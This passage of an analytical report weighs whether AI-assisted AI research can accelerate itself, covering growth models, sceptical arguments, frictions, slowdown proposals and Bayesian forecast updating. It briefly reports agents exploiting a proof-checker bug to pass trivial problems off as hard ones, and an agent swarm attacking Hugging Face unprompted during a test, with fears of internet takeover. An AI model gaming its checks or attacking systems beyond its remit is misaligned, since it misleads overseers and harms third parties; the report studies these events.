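- Higher output also pays for more chips to run experiments and AI researchers.

The "output" can be a whole country's or one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think the single-company version is already happening, since laboratories with better models can afford more chips. But they expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and a company that grows by outbidding its rivals for chips does not add to the world's total.

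Passing the threshold today doesn't guarantee staying above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways acceleration could turn out to be a "growth spurt". First, AI might be good at improving only one part of the training process. If training needs two steps that each take half the computing, and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling until AI can improve the other. Second, some kinds of improvement have low limits. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

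Training compute can also be a bottleneck. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms (higher $A$) help only up to the scale of the training run, so capability is $T \times \min(A, T)$, where $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. Some evidence supports this kind of limit, since past innovations have helped large models much more than small ones. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected ever larger training runs and had little reason to look for others. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a strong incentive to find methods that work at a fixed scale.

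### A first calibration

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to put numbers into their version of the condition:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per point} \times \text{points per unit of efficiency} > 1.$$

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last term is about 6.5, so a tenfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 15 points. With a return to research of 1, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15%, since $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would be met if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

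The observed gain looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. The loop would then be a little over half as strong as it needs to be for acceleration to sustain itself. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. They also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

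In July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham published a short commentary on their paper through METR. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, including data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

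That is a weaker claim than either side of the debate usually makes. The calibration is most useful for showing which measurement would change the answer. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research input still triples, the gain needed per point falls from 15% to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough.

### What slower compute growth would demand

If limits on money or supplies slow the growth of computing power, software will have to improve faster to keep overall progress at the same pace. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute growth falls to twofold, algorithmic efficiency must grow sixfold a year to keep the total at twelvefold.

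Software progress would have to rise from 1.6 doublings a year to 2.6, a speed-up of 63%. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and progress is proportional to research input, this takes about 2.7 times as much research labour, because $1.63^2 \approx 2.7$. The slowdown would probably affect experiment compute too, which would raise the requirement further. AI could therefore be giving laboratories a great deal of extra labour without visibly accelerating progress.

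### Cotra's calculation

Cotra applied the same reasoning in reverse. METR had found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, mostly because of AI, and Cotra estimated that AI would have to be speeding up the human researchers about tenfold to produce that effect.

The first step is to separate software from compute. Let $c$ be the yearly growth of compute and $s$ the yearly growth of software, both in logarithms, so that overall progress is $c + s$. To double the total without faster compute growth, software growth must rise to $2(c + s) - c = c + 2s$. Compared with the old rate $s$, that is a factor of

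$$2 + \frac{c}{s}.$$

The factor is 3.3 if compute grows fourfold and software grows threefold, and 2.6 if software grows tenfold. Cotra estimates roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step is to work out how much more labour a given software speed-up requires. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that research output rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up software two to three times therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

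The result depends heavily on how much of the overall speed-up is due to AI. The table applies the same two steps to METR's range of plausible speed-ups and to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift if software used to grow 3x a year | If software used to grow 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.8x | 2.2x |
| 1.7x | 6.7x | 4.5x |
| 2x | 11x | 6.8x |
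| 3x | 31x | 18x |

Squaring is also a strong assumption. If labour's share were one third, as the spending estimate suggests, we would have to cube the factor instead, and a 2.5-fold speed-up in software would require a 16-fold labour uplift. If labour's share were 0.8, a roughly threefold uplift would be enough.

If labour and compute are strong complements, more labour alone could not explain the acceleration. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a starting labour share of one half and fixed compute, even unlimited labour can only double research output. If METR is right about AI's role, the acceleration is therefore some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck at Anthropic so far. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the company's experiment compute was also growing, and the bottleneck could still appear at higher levels of AI labour.

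In the third step, Cotra raises the estimate from between four and nine to about ten, because the uplift has to keep growing as the easy ideas run out.

We can check this step with the growth equation. Suppose software used to grow threefold a year, AI has made its growth 2.5 times as fast in logarithmic terms, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows the labour uplift needed to hold that pace, first with Cotra's square root and then with the slightly more favourable values from the fading case.

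| Time at the faster pace | Square root ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$) | Fading case ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| 3 months | 14x | 6.7x |
| 6 months | 32x | 12x |
| 12 months | 170x | 39x |

An uplift of ten is consistent with about two months at the faster pace in the first column and five in the second. Since METR thinks other causes mattered more at first, a fairly short period of AI-driven acceleration is plausible. A full year of it would require a far larger uplift than any the staff have reported. If AI has been the main cause for that long, new ideas must be getting harder to find at a slower rate than $\beta = 1$ implies, which would make self-sustaining acceleration more likely.

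Cotra notes that the estimate agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now speed them up about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but staff estimates have been wrong before. Reasonable inputs to the calculation could also have given anything from about three to thirty, so it could have matched almost any large speedup the staff reported.

Cotra warns in the post's subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The growth model leaves open whether it will. In both columns of the table, $\alpha\lambda$ is below $\beta$, so a laboratory could reach a tenfold uplift on the way to a faster but steady pace. The uplift alone doesn't show that the next doubling of the pace will come sooner than the last.

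### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026) makes the most detailed sceptical argument in this debate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he argues that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

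Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own estimate implies that the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger for acceleration to sustain itself. Much of the difference can come from how one treats the fourfold productivity gain. The table shows the loop's strength for several possible gains in total research output over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the loop's strength is above 1.

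| Gain in research output | Loop strength if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year | If it grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.6x | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 1.3x | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Naam's range corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, roughly the bottom two rows of the first column. One could reach it by assuming either that staff greatly overestimate their productivity or that the fourfold estimate is right but applies only to labour. If labour is a third of research, four times as much labour gives only 1.6 times as much research. METR's Thomas Kwa claims in its *Notes* that coding agents give individual Anthropic researchers an uplift of more than two. Even this is compatible with Naam's range, because twice as much labour at a share of one half gives 1.4 times as much research.

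So Naam's figure is a reasonable reading of the data. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is close to the most favourable reading unless algorithms are improving much faster than threefold a year. If they are improving tenfold a year, the top row is already above the threshold.

The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, sums up the rest of the case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Writing in September, Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

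In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues that large groups of agents working in parallel add less than many people believe. In the model, AI labour would then grow more slowly than the number of copies. If a hundred times as many agents did only ten times as much useful work, AI labour would grow as the square root of $A$, and $\alpha\lambda$ would have to be twice as large to reach the threshold.

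Others have reached similar conclusions in different ways. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. In the essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will keep their self-improvement from compounding. He argues that as a laboratory applies more agents and computing to a problem, more of their work is lost or repeated.

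### The best reply to Naam

One of these arguments, that there is no sign of acceleration, is no longer fair. METR's 1.9x estimate for Anthropic came out less than six weeks after Naam's essay, although outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

The argument from rising costs is weaker than it seems, because the growth equation already includes diminishing returns, as $\beta$, and research input may grow fast enough to overcome them. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate even while each further improvement takes more work. Printing and digital networks accelerated progress by letting more people build on one another's results. Garicano and Imas's finding is therefore compatible with acceleration, though it implies that someone must keep funding the research.

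A more serious problem for Naam is that the calibration averages over more than a year, while the forecast depends on the gain from the next model. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold, even though the average over all 16 would still be 9%. Nobody has published measurements showing whether the gains came that late, but an even spread is unlikely because coding agents were of little proven use at the start of the period.

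A loop that is five times too weak today could also become strong enough without a sudden breakthrough. Part of the work still depends on people, and AI can supply a larger share of the labour as it takes over more tasks. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. It cites preliminary evidence that such a workforce could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. In the essay that Smith quotes, Patel adds that today's AI works at about ten times human speed and that automated researchers would work around the clock.

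These numbers describe labour, so they don't resolve the objection about computing power: a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. The numbers also don't resolve Naam's doubts about whether agents work well together. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

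Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, likewise attribute experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. The most direct remedy would be for a laboratory to randomly assign amounts of labour and experiment compute to its teams and measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI labour could replace human labour in these experiments to reduce the cost.

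They also propose a much cheaper survey, in which managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. For example, if their answers were 10%, 20% and 60%, labour and compute would be complements, because the two separate gains compound to only 32%. A laboratory could run the survey in a week, although the answers would be as subjective as any other staff estimate.

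## Frictions that growth models leave out

In the growth equation with $\lambda = 1$, a hundred times as much research compresses a year of progress into less than four days, but real laboratories would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation also assumes that laboratories always go as fast as they can and that improvements arrive steadily, although the field may need a method that nobody has invented yet.

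### Physical time

Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed but can't replace them all. Deep learning is largely an experimental science, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them. The durations below are rough figures typical of current practice.

| Process | Typical duration | What it slows |
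|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Several months | Every route that needs a new model |
| Turning a silicon wafer into finished chips | Three to five months | Scaling |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | About two years | Scaling |
| Designing a new AI chip | Two to three years | Self-improvement through better hardware |
| Building and equipping a chip plant | Three to five years | Scaling |
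| Clinical trials of a new drug | Six years or more | Medical discoveries, but not AI research |

Training runs are more flexible than the table suggests. A laboratory that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training now, or it can wait for better chips and methods and train for less time. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate $g$, a run of length $L$ that ends on that date gets effective compute proportional to

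$$L\,e^{-gL},$$

which is highest when $L = 1/g$. With 3.8-fold growth a year, the best length is nine months. With tenfold growth it is about five months, and with hundredfold growth about two and a half. Faster progress therefore makes shorter runs worthwhile, so training time slows a feedback loop without setting a fixed limit on its pace.

Hardware is less flexible. If an AGI began designing a chip on its first day and the work took as long as it does now, the chip would reach data centres more than two years later. That would be too late to affect a one-year transition to ASI, but a ten-year transition would leave time for about three generations of chips. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, manufacturing it would still take months.

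Collectives of existing models can grow with almost no delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Software ideas that researchers can test on small models are also quick to try.

The time that physical processes take also affects whether a system meets the definition of ASI. Under DeepMind's definition, an ASI might have to do in one year what a huge team of experts did in ten. If the experts spent three of those years waiting for cell cultures or trial patients, a system that needed the same experiments would also need at least three years. A system might therefore pass the test in mathematics and software years before it could pass in medicine.

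The time between one laboratory's successive frontier models is a rough public indicator of this friction. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then announced Mythos Preview in April, leaving gaps of about three months and two months. Laboratories work on several models at once, so a gap can be shorter than a training run. If AI labour keeps growing but the gaps stop shrinking and each model improves on the last by no more than before, physical time has probably begun to limit progress. In mid-2026, human attention still seemed to be the tighter limit at Anthropic, where staff had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue.

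### The possible need for a new paradigm

Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough even for AGI. Many researchers are already working on some of the missing pieces, such as models that keep learning after training. A paradigm change, such as a completely new architecture, is almost impossible to predict.

Anthropic observes that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. Suppose that ASI needs one more such idea, that people working without AI would find one every eight years on average, and that AI makes the search four times as fast. The average wait is then two years, but a smooth growth curve doesn't show how much the wait could vary. If discovery is equally likely at any moment, there is a 22% chance of finding the idea within six months and a 14% chance that it takes more than four years.

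In a DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier" that could slow AI progress. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, argues that AI learns from text in which people have already turned experience into concepts such as force and causality, and that a model can recombine those concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones without experience of the physical world. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only science from before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism. If they are right, AI would have to discover new concepts through contact with the world, and its progress could slow to the speed of physical experiments.

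Hassabis has proposed a less demanding test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911, physicists had special relativity, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A system could therefore pass this test by brilliantly combining existing ideas and still fail the pre-Newtonian one.

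Failure would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that the system had too little data. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. A pass would be convincing only if the developers had kept out later knowledge, which can get in through misdated documents and modern editors' notes.

Two mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against a low ceiling on what recombining existing ideas can achieve. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes the machine-checked proof. But people had posed both problems and developed the concepts used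 to state them, so the AI didn't have to decide what was worth asking. The results also don't show that AI can't form new concepts, since a proof may contain one.

One could look for concepts that AI introduced and scientists then used on other problems. There are few clear examples so far, which fits Ord's view that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions. The barrier would appear to be binding if AI kept solving the problems people gave it while new concepts still came only from people, and larger training runs did little to change that. From his experience, however, Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, which suggests that more computing power may also help researchers find the next paradigm.

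Even if the barrier is real, groups of AGIs might get around it. They would have some advantages over human organisations. For example, an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, which would reduce the need for layers of management. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AIs in such groups could grow 25-fold a year.

Human groups also benefit from their members' differences, but copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots. The specialisation in today's agent groups is often superficial, sometimes no more than a different prompt. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested and organised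 a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

If no single copy of an AI could form a new concept, a million copies might not either. They could still outperform human organisations wherever existing concepts are enough. DeepMind's definition of ASI requires superiority across a broad range of tasks, so such a collective might qualify while remaining worse than people at founding new sciences.

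### Deliberate slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in AI research, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

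Amodei's plan would slow AI progress without halting training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as Anthropic has now committed to allow. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If that time fell between AGI and ASI, it would lengthen a six-year transition by 17–33%, and a two-year transition, the kind of fast scenario that motivates a slowdown, by 50–100%.

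Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem this condition addresses. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race. Each would gain most by continuing while the other slowed, and lose most by slowing alone. Continuing is better for each laboratory whatever the other does, so both race. If each could check on the other, neither would have to risk slowing alone for long. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and verification systems for weapons took decades to build.

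Governments can also impose delays. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. They returned 19 days later, on July 1. That month's executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls it a licensing system in practice. These measures restrict access to finished models, so they do little to slow research unless they also reduce the revenue that funds it or stop staff from using the models.

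Laboratories have also slowed some of their own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security, and that OpenAI's new safety requirements could slow its releases. The article, which draws on more than two dozen sources, also reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models are safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and people with strong fears may be more likely to talk to a reporter, but both companies have publicly acknowledged that they may have to hold back.

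Competition, by contrast, pushes labs to move faster. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, yet OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

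Rivalry between countries makes agreement on a slowdown harder still, because people on each side suspect that it would benefit the other. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the United States would give up its lead. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" against China.

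In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement as one of them. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks international agreement is probably necessary.

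The most useful indicator is how much training time laboratories have given up. So far there has been a pause at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic, but METR still found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. Slowdown would have begun to limit progress if several leading laboratories moved chips from training to serving customers and their internal evaluators confirmed that unreleased models were improving more slowly. A promise to slow down or a late release is much weaker evidence.

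### Release dates and capability dates

If laboratories hold their best models back for longer, public scores may flatten while progress continues inside the companies. The effect depends on how the release lag changes, where the lag is the time between a laboratory reaching a level of capability and the public getting it. If internal capability grows at a steady rate $r$ and the lag is $\ell$, public capability grows at

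$$r\left(1 - \frac{d\ell}{dt}\right).$$

The table applies this to a capability index.

| Internal gain over a year | Release lag during the year | Public gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Stays at 2 months | 15 points |
| 15 points | Grows from 2 to 8 months | 7.5 points |
| 30 points | Grows from 2 to 8 months | 15 points |
| 15 points | Grows by 12 months, with no releases | 0 |
| 15 points | Shrinks from 8 to 2 months | 22.5 points |

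A constant lag, such as a fixed 30-day government review, delays public data but doesn't change the slope. A growing lag can completely hide a doubling of the pace, as in the third row. When a laboratory releases its backlog, the public index can show an acceleration that never happened.

The lag between internal and public models already matters. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The Riemann proof and the hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model support this. Some insiders want to keep future frontier models internal and sell products built on them, so outsiders might never be able to test the models directly.

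Forecasters should therefore record at least two dates for each model: when it gained a capability and when it was released. The capability date is often harder to find than the release date, but any public result sets a latest possible date for it. For example, a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 had that ability by then, even if Anthropic never releases it. Staff surveys can also help. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers were already estimating how much Mythos Preview helped them, before the company announced it in April.

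If public scores flatten, these other sources can help explain why. Continued discoveries by unreleased models and growing use of computing power inside the companies would suggest that they are withholding models. If both levelled off, and embedded evaluators found little difference between internal and public models, progress would probably have slowed. Withholding can eventually slow progress too, because a model that customers can't use brings in less money for chips. In a fast transition, though, a laboratory could reach ASI before the lost revenue had much effect, and perhaps before the public had access to AGI.

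## Revising a forecast when the indicators move

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast how much AI would be speeding up AI progress by November. Even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more, as Lifland and colleagues later acknowledged. The group then inferred a speed-up of about 1.7x from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and five days after METR published the assessment, it moved its forecast of a fully automated AI researcher to 2027. Whether one measurement justifies such a large revision depends on how likely that measurement would have been if the acceleration were temporary.

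### Updating step by step

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining new evidence with existing beliefs, turns this into arithmetic. A forecaster can apply it in four steps:

1. Write down a probability for each hypothesis, so that together they make 100%.
2. For each indicator, state in advance how probable each reading would be if each hypothesis were true. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods.
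3. When a reading arrives, multiply each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100% again.
4. Record which later reading would reverse the change, and when it should appear.

For a hypothesis $H_i$ and a reading $E$, the third step is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}.$$

Likelihoods don't have to add up to 1 across the hypotheses, because the same reading can be probable under several of them. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter when revising the forecast. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if a rival is, and a ratio of 1 means the observation isn't evidence for either one over the other.

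The likelihoods are guesses, and people who make them after seeing the indicator's reading can usually choose ones that support what they already believed. Writing them down beforehand lets other people see exactly which guess they disagree with, though the guesses may still be wrong.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. A forecaster starts by assigning a 10% probability to progress levelling off, 45% to steady growth, 30% to a single speed-up and 15% to self-sustaining acceleration. An evaluator then finds that the pace of progress has doubled, and two quarters later finds that it has risen again.

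| | Levels off | Steady | Speeds up once | Self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| Likelihood of a doubled pace | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability after that reading | 1% | 25% | 49% | 25% |
| Likelihood of a further rise | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability after both readings | 0% | 9% | 36% | 54% |

The products for the first reading are 0.005, 0.09, 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 0.365. Dividing each product by that total gives the third row. Steady growth has a likelihood of 0.2 because a noisy index or a lucky run of models can look like a doubling.

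The first reading raises self-sustaining acceleration from 15% to 25% only because it counts against the hypotheses in the first two columns. The doubling was equally probable under self-sustaining acceleration and a single speed-up, so a single speed-up remains twice as probable. The second reading is three times as probable under self-sustaining acceleration as under a single speed-up, which puts that hypothesis ahead.

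METR's 1.9x estimate for Anthropic resembles the first reading. METR also attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI. This is some evidence for a feedback loop, because a one-time speed-up could just as well have come from better training methods. But AI assistance can also cause a one-time speed-up.

After the first reading, the forecaster should write down what would undo the change. Suppose the next measurement found the pace back at its old rate, with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability of steady growth would rise to 61%, and the probability of self-sustaining acceleration would fall to 5%, lower than where it started.

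The result depends on both the starting probabilities and the likelihoods. A sceptic who began with 20, 50, 25 and 5% would end up at 31% for self-sustaining acceleration after both rises, instead of 54%. If the original forecaster thought a further rise had a 0.4 chance under a single speed-up, perhaps because speed-ups take a year to play out, the 54% would fall to 40%. The chance of a further rise under a single speed-up is probably the assumption most worth debating.

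### When computing power stalls

The same table can be used for frictions. Suppose the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold drops from 2.5-fold to below 1.5-fold. This would be fairly likely if progress were levelling off, because investors would lose interest, so its likelihood might be 0.4. It would be unlikely under steady growth (0.05), because it would then be hard for effective compute to keep growing at its old rate. It could also happen after a single speed-up, if the spending boom that caused it ended (0.15), or during self-sustaining acceleration, if memory or electricity ran short (0.1).

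After the two earlier readings, the stall leaves the probabilities at 0, 4, 48 and 48%. The probability of self-sustaining acceleration has fallen six percentage points, and that of levelling off is still below 1%. If the stall had been the first reading, it would have raised the probability of levelling off from 10% to 33%.

The difference comes from the likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.02, which together had almost eliminated the hypothesis of levelling off. Few people know their likelihoods well enough to justify that. Keeping every hypothesis at 2% or more guards against errors in the likelihoods. With that minimum, the stall would have raised the probability of levelling off to about 7%.

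A stall in compute also makes the next measurement of pace more informative, because it tests whether progress can accelerate without more compute. Suppose that, after compute stalls, the chance of the pace still rising two quarters later is 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6 under the four hypotheses. If the pace is still rising then, the probability of self-sustaining acceleration goes from 48% to 85%, and if it isn't, the probability drops to 29%. These likelihoods must account for the stall, because reusing the ones from the first table would understate how surprising another rise would be.

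### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each reading adds information the others don't contain. For example, suppose a chart has a 0.6 chance of showing acceleration if the acceleration is real and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. A chart that shows acceleration then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If three independent charts like this all showed acceleration, their combined ratio would be 27, which would raise a 25% belief to 90%.

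Now suppose all three use the same company's benchmark scores, and there is a 10% chance of a flaw in those scores that would make every chart show acceleration regardless. The combined ratio is then

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6^3}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^3} \approx 2.7,$$

and the belief only goes up to 48%. A single chart with the same possible flaw would have a ratio of 2.3, so the other two add almost nothing.

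Much of the agreement among forecasters in November is of this kind. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several quantities to a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The results look like confirmation of one another:

| Quantity extrapolated | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
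| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

But most of the recent data behind these lines come from Anthropic, and some are its employees' impressions. If Anthropic's pace is a poor guide to the field, several of the dates could be wrong for the same reason.

Forecasting models overlap too. METR mentions that one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's timelines model, so agreement between the two models is weak support for either. Forecasters also influence one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who was already shortening his forecasts, cites the safety researcher Paul Christiano's interview with Patel as a further reason to do so. Treating Christiano's and Häggström's views as independent support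 for a short timeline therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

OpenAI's November figures on its own research are more useful here than another analysis of Anthropic's index would be, because a flaw in Anthropic's benchmarks could not have produced them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call OpenAI's figures similar to Anthropic's but less alarming, and taken alone they are weaker evidence of acceleration.

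### Announcements, gaps and medians

An announcement is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to make it if the hypothesis were false. Companies make bold statements about AI in good years and bad ones. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks some of the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five that had come due by September was right. The sample is tiny, and the site picked predictions for being loud, but most announcements also reach forecasters because they are loud.

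An announcement that everyone expected should barely change a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks people who revised their forecasts in November what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling the public. If someone had been 90% sure that METR would find a doubling, the finding could multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1.11, because the finding's likelihood under that hypothesis cannot exceed 1 and its overall probability was already 0.9. A 15% belief in self-sustaining acceleration could rise to no more than 17%. Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions were in the right direction but months late, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

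Missing evidence, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, is harder to handle. If the company would have removed it whether or not the acceleration was going to last, a forecaster can't learn anything about that question from the redactions. Readers still have METR's conclusion, which they have to treat as expert testimony. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that METR would have reached the same conclusion even if it were false can't give it a likelihood ratio above 10, however strong the hidden evidence is. Forecasters also have to allow for selection, because a company whose agents hardly helped its researchers would have little reason to publish an automation index.

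The other common mistake is to move the median when only the tail should move. In the earlier illustration, the transition lasts six years at a steady pace, three after a single speed-up and two with self-sustaining acceleration. After the first reading in the worked example, the median is three years. If new evidence then multiplies the odds of self-sustaining acceleration by 1.5, its probability rises from 25% to 33%, but the median stays at three years. Cutting the median to two and a half years would be wrong, but reporting only the median would hide the change in probability.

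Evidence can also push the near and distant parts of a forecast in different directions. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. The author also thought there was a reasonable case that the same steady trend made automation by 2033 more likely, but that other evidence outweighed it.

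Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or hyperbolic, margins of error widen so fast that a mean or median may be of little use for decisions. A government that has to prepare for a two-year transition needs to know whether the probability of one is 15% or 50%.

### Several models, reweighted

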